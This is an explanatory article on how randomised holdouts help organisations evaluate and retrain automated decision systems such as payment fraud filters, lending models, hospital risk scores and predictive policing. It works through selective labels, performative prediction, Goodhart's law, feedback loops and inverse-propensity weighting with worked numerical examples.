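# Randomised holdouts as a defence against metric gaming and feedback loops in deployed decision systems

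## What is a randomised holdout, and which problems is it meant to solve?

A randomised holdout is a randomly chosen group of people or cases that an organisation leaves out of an automated decision system. The organisation keeps running the system for everyone else and tracks what happens to both groups. Organisations do this because a system that blocks payments, sets interest rates or ranks a news feed also changes the records they would use to judge it.

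Payment fraud is the clearest example. A filter scores each incoming payment for risk and blocks those that score too high. If it lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder usually notices eventually and disputes it, and the company learns of the mistake from that dispute (a "chargeback"). But when the filter blocks an honest payment, the company doesn't find out, because no money moved, so there is nothing to dispute, and the payment looks the same in the records as a blocked fraudulent one.

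Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, worked on this problem at eBay. Their training data held about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million payments that an older system had blocked, whose outcomes are unknown. (Those numbers describe the training mix, not how often eBay blocks payments.) They had a language model write a scoring rule for the blocked payments, which relies mainly on the risk score that the newest fraud model gives each one. That score may well be a sensible guess, but it is a prediction used in place of an outcome, and nobody knows how many of the blocked payments were fraud.

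### The basic terms

A *decision system* is a model together with the actions that follow from its outputs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the model makes a prediction for each person and a rule turns that prediction into a yes or a no. The simplest rule is a threshold. An organisation that screens payments, for example, can change which ones it blocks by moving the threshold, without changing the model.

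The *treated group* is the people or cases to which the organisation applies the system's decisions. It includes payments that the filter approves as well as those it blocks. The *randomised holdout*, or *holdout*, is the randomly chosen group to which the organisation does not apply the system's decisions. For example, a payments company might choose one payment in a hundred at random and let it through whatever its score.

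The holdout is meant to estimate the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened to the same people or cases without the system. No one can observe this for a single blocked payment, but for a whole population an estimate is enough. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about the fraud filter at the payments company Stripe, Manapat asks for a statistical picture of the transactions the company would have had with no blocking.

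The *goal* is what the organisation wants from the system, such as plenty of honest trade and little fraud. The organisation cannot measure this directly, so it picks a *target metric*, a number that stands in for the goal, and rewards the system or its team for improving it. One example is the share of completed payments that nobody disputes. The *optimiser* is whatever pushes the number up. It may be a training process, a product team, or the people subject to the decisions, who have their own reasons for wanting a better score.

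Randomised holdouts are easy to confuse with *held-out test data*, an older term in machine learning for cases with known outcomes that developers keep out of training and later use to test the model. Qu and colleagues tested their filter on payments from April to July 2026, which they had not used to train the model or to choose between candidates. At the setting that catches 80% of the fraudulent money, 55.15% of the flagged money was fraudulent, up from 47.09% under the existing production model. Such a test shows whether a model still works on later data, but not what would have happened in those months with no filter, because a payment has to go through before anyone can charge it back. Manapat distinguishes the two by using "hold back" for the payments that Stripe lets through at random and "holdout set" for the test data.

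### Outcomes that nobody sees

In machine learning, a *label* is the known outcome attached to a case. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave the name "selective labels" to data in which earlier decisions determine which cases have labels. Their example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample because judges chose them. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes, earlier bail decisions have therefore removed from the data some of the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict.

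D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. If the model rejected an applicant whom an officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the borrower had defaulted. But there was no repayment record for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would approve. The company could therefore test the model's extra refusals but not its extra approvals, which is a problem for a lender that hopes to offer credit to more people.

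D'Amour uses a theorem of Ben-Michael and colleagues to calculate how much uncertainty this leaves when the model is compared with one group of officers. If a wrong refusal counts as ℓ times as bad as a wrong approval, the best and worst assessments of the model that the data allow differ by (1 + ℓ) times the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept. If that share is one in ten and the two errors count equally, the gap is twenty percentage points. Either the officers or the model made the right decision about each of those applicants, so these cases alone could make the model's error rate anywhere from ten points lower than the officers' to ten points higher. The gap does not depend on sample size, so collecting more data of the same kind will not close it.

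Lenders can use similar applicants who got a loan to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, but only if the records contain everything the officers acted on. An officer may have refused one of two people with identical files for a reason that nobody wrote down, which makes the approved borrower a poor guide to the refused applicant. An automated filter avoids this problem because its inputs are on file, but it has a worse one. It approves nothing above its threshold, so there are no similar approved cases to base an estimate on.

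Which outcomes are missing depends on the type of action. Blocking a payment hides its outcome. Insurers have the reverse problem because they establish fraud only in the claims they investigate, so *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes investigating some low-risk claims at random. Leaving random claims uninvestigated would not reveal whether they were fraudulent. Similarly, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they select for investigation.

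The missing outcomes can also push a filter towards strictness. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) point out in *SR-Fraud*, a fraud detection paper from work at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that missed fraud shows up in settled transactions, while the outcomes of wrongly blocked transactions are never seen. A team that fixes only the mistakes it can see will correct the filter where it is too lenient but not where it is too strict. The filter could then grow stricter each year without anyone deciding that it should. Complaints from blocked customers presumably offset this a little, though they don't show how many blocks were wrong.

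### Outcomes that the system changes

Other decisions leave an outcome in the records but change what that outcome is. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. They give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. The bank's repayment records are complete and accurate, but they cover only loans at the rates that the model led the bank to set.

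The worry is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity and thereby invalidate itself. Perdomo and colleagues turned it into mathematics. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once an organisation acts on a model with parameters θ, where ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the model's average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

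PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> [ℓ(z; θ)]

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the error of the model on a single case z, and E denotes the average over cases from D(θ).

Their smallest worked example is a coin whose bias shifts with the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to two groups of borrowers. Suppose that 70% of group A and 30% of group B would default without a model, and that each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the real rate by 0.2 points. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% and 30%. Once the bank acts on those predictions, the real rates become 74% and 26%. The bank retrains, the rates move again, and the process settles at 75% and 25%. The predictions then match the real default rates, and the bank cannot tell from its current data that the rates would be 70% and 30% without the model.

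Yet another model has the smallest squared error. It predicts rates of about 83% and 17% for the two groups, while the real rates under it are about 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions reduce the error because they push both groups towards outcomes that are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however strongly predictions influence the data, and also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

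*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two hospital examples to show how accuracy can mislead. A model that predicts a high chance of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies and the prediction looks correct, which makes it *self-fulfilling*. A model that predicts readmission may prompt a follow-up that keeps the patient well. The prediction then looks wrong, which makes it *self-negating*. If the hospital judged the models on accuracy alone, it would keep the first and scrap the second.

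### A target metric that rises without the goal

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed what is now called Goodhart's law in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. In his wording, any observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart (2006) applied this wording to the European Central Bank. The version in general use is later and blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

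Suppose the payments company rewards its fraud team for the share of completed payments that nobody disputes. The team can raise that share by lowering the threshold and blocking more payments. Some of the extra blocks stop thieves, but the rest turn away honest customers, and the metric does not include that loss. This is *metric gaming*, which means raising the target metric without a matching gain in the goal. It can happen without bad faith, and training a model on the same reward would lead to the same behaviour. The missing outcomes make the problem worse because the company cannot count the honest customers it turned away.

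People subject to a system's decisions can game it too. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) mentions loan applicants who open several credit lines to improve their files, which does not improve their ability to repay. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses such behaviour mathematically. It assumes that the training data are clean and that people start to manipulate their inputs only afterwards, so a model trained on honest data can still go wrong in use.

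Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that performative prediction is not the same as Goodhart's law, and their example seems decisive. A navigation service names the fastest route, many drivers take it, and the route becomes congested even though nobody manipulated anything.

### Feedback loops

A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's decisions alter the data from which the organisation later judges or retrains it. Pagan and colleagues sort such loops into five types by asking which part of the process the decision alters, and lending can exhibit all five:

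- In a sampling loop the decision alters who turns up, as when members of a group with many refusals stop applying.
- In an individual loop it alters the person, for instance when a loan changes how creditworthy the borrower really is.
- In a feature loop it alters only the recorded characteristics, as when a repaid loan raises a credit score.
- In a model loop it determines which cases enter the next training set, since only granted loans produce repayment data, and selective labels then carry over from one model to the next.
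- In an outcome loop it alters the result itself, as the higher interest rate does.

The cycle closes only if the organisation uses the altered data again. If a bank's interest rates caused defaults but the bank never retrained or re-evaluated its model on them, the prediction would be performative but there would be no loop. Pagan and colleagues call individual and feature loops adversarial when people respond strategically to get a better decision. The applicant with the extra credit lines is in an adversarial feature loop. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule is in an adversarial individual loop, though hardly anyone would call that gaming. Fybish and Susnjak adopt the five types and also distinguish loops by the direction of their effect, as self-fulfilling or self-negating.

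Pagan and colleagues simulated a feedback loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. Feedback loops can also be helpful. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and a feature loop corrected the error as new clicks came in.

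Organisations have two main defences against these problems, the holdout and the *hidden metric*. A holdout compares outcomes in the treated group with outcomes over the same period in a randomly chosen group outside the system. A hidden metric is a second measure of the goal that the optimiser does not see and gains nothing by improving. An audit compares changes in this measure with changes in the target metric, and can do so using only the treated group.

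## How does an untreated random group show what would have happened?

A holdout can stand in for the treated group only if the two groups would have had similar outcomes under the same treatment. Groups chosen by judgement often fail this condition. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters et al., 2012) illustrates the problem with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. But surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall only because doctors had used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat.

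Stone size is a *confounder*, meaning it influences both which treatment a patient gets and how well the patient does. As with the refused loan applicants, comparing similar cases helps only if the records contain every confounder. Random assignment works even if some are missing, because when a coin toss decides the treatment, nothing about the patient can influence the choice, and any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance.

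If a payments company exempts one customer in a hundred, chosen at random, from its fraud filter, the exempt group will contain roughly the same mix of honest customers and thieves as the rest, even if the company doesn't know what distinguishes them. If it exempted its most trusted customers instead, it would learn only how trusted customers behave without a filter.

### The difference in means

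Statisticians make this argument precise with *potential outcomes*, the outcomes that a person would have under each treatment. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, set out the standard notation. Suppose a company has N customers and wants to know how its system affects the yearly profit from each. For customer i:

- Y<sub>i</sub>(1) is the profit if the company applies the system to that customer.
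- Y<sub>i</sub>(0) is the profit if it does not.

The effect on customer i is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). The company sees only one of the two profits, which the statistician Paul Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference". What it can estimate is the average effect, τ:

τ = (1/N) Σ<sub>all</sub> [Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0)]

Here Σ<sub>all</sub> means the sum over all N customers. The company puts N<sub>t</sub> customers in the treated group and the other N<sub>c</sub> in the holdout, at random, and subtracts one average from the other:

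τ̂ = (1/N<sub>t</sub>) Σ<sub>treated</sub> Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − (1/N<sub>c</sub>) Σ<sub>holdout</sub> Y<sub>i</sub>(0)

The hat on τ̂ marks it as an estimate, calculated only from profits that the company observes. It works because every customer has the same chance of landing in the treated group. Averaged over all possible draws, the treated group's mean therefore equals the mean of Y<sub>i</sub>(1) over all N customers, including those who ended up in the holdout. Likewise, the holdout's mean equals the mean of Y<sub>i</sub>(0) over all N customers. The difference between these two averages is τ.

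A company with four customers makes this easy to check by hand, if we pretend to know both outcomes for each of them:

| Customer | Profit with the system | Profit without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 1 |

There are six ways to put two of the four in the holdout, and they give estimates of 7, 3, 2, 0, −1 and −5. These average 1, the true effect, although none of them equals 1. So randomisation removes systematic error, but a single small experiment can still be badly wrong.

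Larger groups make τ̂ more precise. Its variance is usually estimated as s<sub>t</sub>²/N<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>c</sub>²/N<sub>c</sub>, where s<sub>t</sub>² and s<sub>c</sub>² are the variances of the outcomes within the treated group and the holdout. When the holdout is much the smaller group, the second term is usually much the larger, so adding customers to the treated group barely reduces the variance. The groups don't have to be equal, though. *Affordable Uplift* (Haupt, Jacob and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven experimental marketing datasets. In ten of them the treated group was larger than the untreated one, in one case by 17 to 1.

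Athey and Imbens also show how to judge whether a difference could be due to chance, using an experiment on a job-training programme. The 185 people in the programme later earned about $1,790 more on average than the 260 outside it. If the programme had no effect on anyone, each person would have earned the same in either group, so an analyst can reshuffle the group labels many times and see what differences chance alone produces. Only 0.44% of the reshuffles gave a difference as large as the real one.

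Using a holdout this way assumes that each customer's outcome depends only on that customer's own treatment. Athey and Imbens mention vaccination as the classic exception, since vaccinating some people also protects others. If treating one group changes outcomes in the holdout, which is called *interference*, the holdout no longer shows what would have happened without the system.

### Stripe's fraud filter

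In the talk on Stripe's filter, recorded in 2018, Manapat describes a simple way to put randomisation into a system that blocks payments. Stripe blocks payments that score above 50, but picks 5% of them at random and lets them through. His example uses a million payments, with numbers that he calls fake:

| Score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
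| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Each payment that Stripe lets through with a score above the line represents 20 payments with scores above it. The 4,000 observed frauds therefore imply about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000 high-scoring payments, and the 1,000 honest payments imply about 20,000 honest ones.

These numbers give two standard measures. *Precision* is the share of payments marked for blocking that are fraudulent, which is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of all fraud that the filter catches. Of about 90,000 frauds, 80,000 are above the line and 10,000 below it, so recall is 89%. Stripe could not have calculated either measure without the random 5%, but obtaining it meant letting through 4,000 frauds that the filter would otherwise have stopped. To avoid this, *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, estimates wrongful blocks without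 letting extra cases through.

The same figures give the difference in means. With no blocking, about 90,000 frauds and 910,000 honest payments would go through. With the filter fully on, 10,000 frauds and 890,000 honest payments would. The filter therefore prevents eight frauds and blocks two honest payments per hundred attempted payments. Stripe would get the same estimate by exempting 5% of all payments, because payments below the blocking threshold go through either way.

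Real fraud is much rarer than in the example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at roughly one payment in a thousand and reports that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures refer to all attempted payments, a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds, and the filter blocks about 1,000 honest payments. Even if it caught every fraud, half of its blocks would be mistakes. This calculation is rough, and Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* gives a lower rate of wrongful blocks, under 0.05%. Still, a filter can be right about 99.9% of honest payments and wrong about many of the payments it blocks, so a company needs to know precision as well as the error rate among honest customers.

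### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

Letting through the same share of payments at every score is wasteful. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe learns little by letting it through, whereas one with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat imagines a risk team that is willing to let through $10,000 of fraud a month for evaluation. That budget is best spent mostly on payments that score near the blocking threshold.

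Stripe therefore made the chance of release depend on the score. It lets through many payments with a score of 51, fewer at 60, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. The rule that turns a score into a probability is called a *propensity function*. For each payment, the software looks up the probability, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and releases the payment if the number is below the probability. It then logs the score, the probability, the action it would normally have taken and the action it took.

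The released payments are no longer a fair sample of what the filter blocks, because doubtful cases are over-represented. *Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects this by counting each observed case as one divided by its probability of having been observed. If Stripe released a payment with probability 0.01, that payment counts as 100, representing itself and 99 similar ones that stayed blocked. The estimated number of frauds is

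F̂ = Σ<sub>observed</sub> Y<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>

where Y<sub>i</sub> is now 1 if payment i is fraudulent and 0 if not, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of letting it through. A fraudulent payment adds 1/p<sub>i</sub> to the sum with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and adds nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is p<sub>i</sub> × 1/p<sub>i</sub> = 1, just as if Stripe had counted it directly. Survey statisticians have used this formula since 1952, under the name Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Precision and recall are ratios of two such sums, so they can be slightly off on average in small samples, but this error shrinks as the sample grows.

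The method needs every p<sub>i</sub> to be above zero. If a company never releases a payment with a score over 95, weighting can't show how many of those payments were honest. The method also needs the probabilities to be right. Stripe knows them because it set them itself when it randomised deliberately, but an analyst using the loan officers' records would have to guess how likely an officer was to approve each applicant.

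Researchers in other fields have proposed much the same design. Haupt and colleagues suggest it for choosing which customers receive a marketing offer, with most of the randomness near the model's decision threshold. In their simulations, it made data collection cheaper, and models trained on the reweighted data performed competitively. For insurance claims, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* recommends making the chance of investigation proportional to the predicted chance of fraud.

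Manapat demonstrates the calculation with a tiny log. After he drops a payment that stayed blocked, four remain:

| Score | Probability of release | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |

With the blocking line at 50, the filter would block the last two payments, which have a total weight of 9. Fraud accounts for 5 of that, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. The total weight of fraud in the log is 6, and the filter catches 5 of that, so recall is 83%.

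If Stripe moved the line to 62, only the last payment would be above it, so precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 83%. If Stripe moved the line down to 40 instead, the filter would block a total weight of 10, of which 6 is fraud, so precision would be 60% and recall 100%. Four payments are far too few to act on, and the apparent gain from moving the line to 62 comes entirely from one honest payment.

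### Testing many policies on one log

Stripe could calculate those results without having run the filter at 40 or 62. An ordinary A/B test compares versions of a system by running each on its own share of the traffic. With a randomised log, a company can test any number of thresholds, or entirely new models, on the same data by working out what each would have done with the logged payments and adding up the weights.

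Manapat says the idea came from a paper on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook. That is almost certainly the one by Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the ads in Microsoft's search engine Bing. They use a more general weight:

w<sub>i</sub> = P*(i) / P(i)

P(i) is the probability that the system would act as it did in case i, and P*(i) is the probability that a candidate policy would have done the same. If the candidate lets every payment through, P*(i) is 1 and the weight is 1/p<sub>i</sub>, as at Stripe.

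Their main experiment varied the minimum score an ad needs to appear above the search results. On each results page, they multiplied this minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks. By reweighting these pages, they estimated how many ads and clicks and how much revenue Bing would have had with higher or lower minimums.

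They then checked the estimates against measured results, which makes this better evidence than Manapat's invented figures. Over the same weeks, they ran another random share of the traffic with minimums about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomised pages showed slightly more ads than pages from the unmodified system, with no significant difference in clicks or revenue. However, the check covered only a modest change, and the estimates quickly became less certain outside the range the experiment had explored.

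A company that tries hundreds of thresholds on one log and picks the winner will tend to pick one whose result was inflated by chance. A 95% confidence interval allows a 5% chance of error for a single policy chosen in advance. With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one interval is wrong could be as high as 20 × 5%, or 100%. Bottou and colleagues therefore use wider intervals that hold for all the candidates at once. For 20 candidates, the simplest version allows each interval an error chance of only 0.25%. They also choose the policy with the best guaranteed performance, to avoid one that looks good only because the log contains little information about it.

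### Where the estimates go wrong

Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over time fluctuated wildly. Manapat traced this to the steep propensity function. A payment that gets through with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left Stripe's 90-day window. In the million-payment example, one extra honest payment with that weight would reduce the estimated precision from 80% to 73%.

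He suggests measuring this instability with a *bootstrap*. The analyst draws a new log of the same length at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates precision and recall. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original estimate is. If Stripe lets more payments through, the spread narrows but fraud increases.

Bottou and colleagues instead ignore every case whose weight exceeds a cap, which in practice they set at the fifth-largest weight in the data. Dropping these cases biases the estimate, but the analyst can bound the bias if they know the largest value the outcome can take. Bottou and colleagues report the resulting uncertainty separately from sampling error, so a company can see which is larger. If sampling error is larger, the company should collect more data in the same way. If the dropped cases add more uncertainty, it should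 randomise differently so that such cases appear more often in the log.

Repeated attempts are a harder problem, because the method treats payments as independent and a thief whose card fails will often try again. Suppose each thief stops after one success or ten failures, and each attempt has a 5% chance of release. About 40% of thieves get a payment through, and Stripe counts each of those payments as 20 frauds, which averages eight per thief. Without the filter, each thief would have succeeded on the first attempt and committed one fraud. Manapat's solution is to randomise whole checkout sessions, so that Stripe either lets through every attempt in a session or blocks them all. This works only to the extent that Stripe can recognise which attempts belong together, and a thief who returns the next day with another card may well look like somebody new.

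Finally, the outcomes arrive late. Manapat allows about 60 days for cardholders to dispute payments, so the estimates always describe an earlier period. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past outcomes alone cannot establish any limit on today's error rate. The proof uses two hypothetical cases with identical records so far. The recent automatic decisions whose outcomes are still unknown were all correct in one case and all wrong in the other. The company cannot tell from its records which case it is in, so it has to assume something about how fast the error rate can change.

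Deng builds that assumption into the estimate by adding the fastest plausible drift multiplied by the average age of the evidence. If the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day and the evidence is 60 days old on average, this adds 0.6 percentage points. The company must choose the drift rate before it sees the results, and if that rate is too low, the real error rate can exceed the supposedly guaranteed limit.

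### Releasing blocked cases or exempting people

Stripe releases some of the payments it would have blocked, which shows how many of its blocks are mistakes. In a 2015 summary of an earlier version of the talk, Manapat asks the broader question of how to measure the difference between the world with the model and the world without it. The two questions would have the same answer if the filter affected only the payments it blocks. But an honest customer may leave for good after one refusal, and a thief who knows about the filter may never attempt a payment. The log of released payments shows neither effect, because it covers only payments that people attempt while the filter is running.

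To measure the effect on customers, the company has to choose people at random, exempt all their payments from the filter for months, and compare how much they buy with how much everyone else buys. The difference includes purchases by customers who would have left after a refusal. This costs more per case, since the exempt customers' most suspicious payments go through along with the doubtful ones. It also doesn't show how many thieves the filter deters, because the filter still checks nearly everyone's payments.

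Exempting people makes more sense as a system takes on more kinds of action. Stripe now responds to a risky payment with whichever of several measures has the highest expected profit, including a puzzle to stop bots and an extra identity check by the customer's bank. If a customer gives up at the identity check, the sale is lost, but the payment does not count as blocked. If Stripe exempted some customers from all these measures, it could see the measures' combined effect, though it would need further experiments to find out which measure caused it.

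The Bing researchers asked how the system would have performed with different minimums "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", so they randomised each page view separately, whoever the user was. Nobody saw one setting consistently enough to react to it. Such an experiment can show that extra ads raise revenue per page, but Bottou and colleagues warn that too many irrelevant ads can teach users to ignore them or push users towards other sites. To find out whether that happens, Bing would have to keep the same users on the same setting, probably for a couple of months. Advertisers are harder to separate than users because several compete in each auction, and the researchers thought it was probably impossible to control for both at once.

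## Does retraining on untreated cases stop a feedback loop?

An organisation that retrains its model every year or so can use a holdout for training as well as measurement. Training each new version on the holdout keeps the effects of the old version out of the training data.

One type of patient is enough to show why this matters. Suppose these patients have a 50% risk of a complication if a hospital leaves them untreated and a 10% risk if it treats them, and that the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model dates from before the treatment existed, and it correctly predicts 50%. The hospital therefore treats these patients, and only 10% have the complication. A new model trained on their records predicts 10%, so the hospital stops treating them and the rate goes back to 50%. The cycle then starts again:

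| Version of the model | Prediction if trained on all patients | Complications that follow | Prediction if trained on a holdout | Complications that follow outside the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

With a holdout, the hospital randomly leaves a few of these patients untreated and trains each new model only on them. Half of them have the complication in each round, so the model keeps predicting a 50% risk and the hospital keeps treating everyone else. However, patients in the holdout are five times as likely to have the complication as those who are treated.

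A model trained this way will look wrong if the hospital checks it against treated patients, because it predicts a 50% risk for a group in which only 10% have the complication. The hospital therefore has to use untreated patients to judge the model as well as to train it. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) recommends using the control groups of randomised trials for this purpose in settings where hospitals otherwise intervene routinely.

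### Naive updating

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens without a holdout. They use the term *naive updating* for fitting a new risk score to the latest data and swapping it in for the old one, as if the old score had not influenced those data. If X stands for what a doctor knows about a patient and Y for the bad outcome, the first score ρ<sub>0</sub> estimates E[Y | X], the risk given X. The next score, ρ<sub>1</sub>, estimates something else:

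E[Y | X, do(ρ<sub>0</sub>)]

Here do(ρ<sub>0</sub>) means that someone calculated the old score and gave it to people who could act on it. Once the hospital replaces ρ<sub>0</sub> with ρ<sub>1</sub>, nobody acts on ρ<sub>0</sub> any more, so ρ<sub>1</sub> describes a situation that has ended. One of the paper's examples is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors learn of the danger from the first score and take patients off the drug. A second score, fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, underestimates how dangerous the drug is.

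To simplify their analysis of repeated updating, Liley and colleagues assume that each score fits its data perfectly, every round has new patients, and the underlying risks stay the same. For a given type of patient, each score is then a function of the previous one, ρ<sub>e+1</sub> = h(ρ<sub>e</sub>). A higher score leads to more treatment and so to fewer bad outcomes, so h slopes downwards and exactly one score reproduces itself. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle there unless they start there, and they tend towards a permanent swing between two values. If treatment and risk respond weakly enough to changes in the score, the scores converge.

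In the hospital example, the scores can either settle or keep alternating if treatment comes in degrees. Suppose the hospital gives treatment in proportion to the score, with the full amount at a score of 50%. The successive scores are 50%, 10%, 42%, 16% and 37%, and they settle near 28%. If treatment instead reaches the full amount at a score of 40%, the scores alternate between 10% and 40% forever.

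A model can settle on accurate predictions while patients remain undertreated. At 28%, the predictions match the outcomes, but patients get little more than half of the treatment and run almost three times the risk they would with all of it. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two risks, 50% and 10%, to argue against aiming for stability. The bank that retrained on its own borrowers had the same problem.

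Liley and colleagues also prove, with a counterexample, that a model may perform worse with each version when people act on its scores, even if the same fitting method would improve it with each version when nobody did. They worry that managers will then refuse an update that looks better on paper. Naive updating does no harm if nobody acts on the score. This can be the case for EuroSCORE II, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, when doctors use it only to inform patients and not to decide who has the operation.

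### Predictive policing

When the hospital acts on a high score, the recorded risk falls, so each update pushes the score back down. Some decisions instead reinforce the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak describe self-fulfilling predictions of death, and a model retrained after them would repeat them with more confidence.

Police patrols can produce this kind of loop without changing how much crime there is. Software such as PredPol forecasts crime in each area from past incidents there. The police send officers to the areas with the highest forecasts, the officers record the crimes they find, and the records go into the next forecast. Lum and Isaac showed in a simulation of Oakland, California, that this could keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) later set out to explain why.

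The model is an urn in which red balls stand for past incidents in area A and black balls for past incidents in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast for area A and the chance that the officer is sent there.

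If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the police could end up sending nine patrols in ten to one of two identical areas. If the rates differ at all, for example 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols that go to the area with more crime approaches 100%.

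This happens because the number of crimes recorded in an area depends on its crime rate multiplied by its share of the patrols. At equal shares, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. That raises B's share of the patrols, which raises its share of the next balls, and nothing reverses the increase. An officer who chose an area by tossing a fair coin would eventually get the right answer, because crime in both areas would have the same chance of being recorded.

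Real police records also include crimes that residents report, with or without a patrol in the area. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If the police give both kinds of record equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, then under the paper's formula about 54% of patrols go to B, which has 52% of the crime. That error is small, and far from sending every patrol to B. It grows when the areas differ more. For two areas of Oakland where the right split is 61 to 39, the same formula gives 66 to 34.

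Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of what the officers find. In their urn model, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides whether police patrol area A or area B. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and keep the record only if its colour differs from the first. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. When crime rates are equal, the surviving records are in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B, so each area contributes the same number on average. Ensign and colleagues note that this method is related to inverse-propensity weighting. Weighting would waste less data, because the police could keep every record.

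In simulations of the urn with Oakland data, the uncorrected version sent all patrols to the busier area when it used only the officers' discoveries, and the corrected version came close to the right split. Ensign and colleagues then ran PredPol's algorithm for a simulated year, 300 times. Its forecasts varied wildly from run to run until the correction was added, which kept them near the right values, though with a lot of noise. The simulated crimes came from estimates of drug use, and the officers found them at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is uneven and that their correction might fail as a result.

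So the remedy depends on how the action affects the data. The hospital's treatment changes outcomes, so the hospital needs untreated patients to see what outcomes would be without treatment. A patrol mainly reveals outcomes, and a neighbourhood without patrols would yield no discoveries. The police therefore need some patrols assigned without using the forecast, or at least a known chance of a patrol in every neighbourhood. Insurers looking for fraudulent claims are in the same position as the police.

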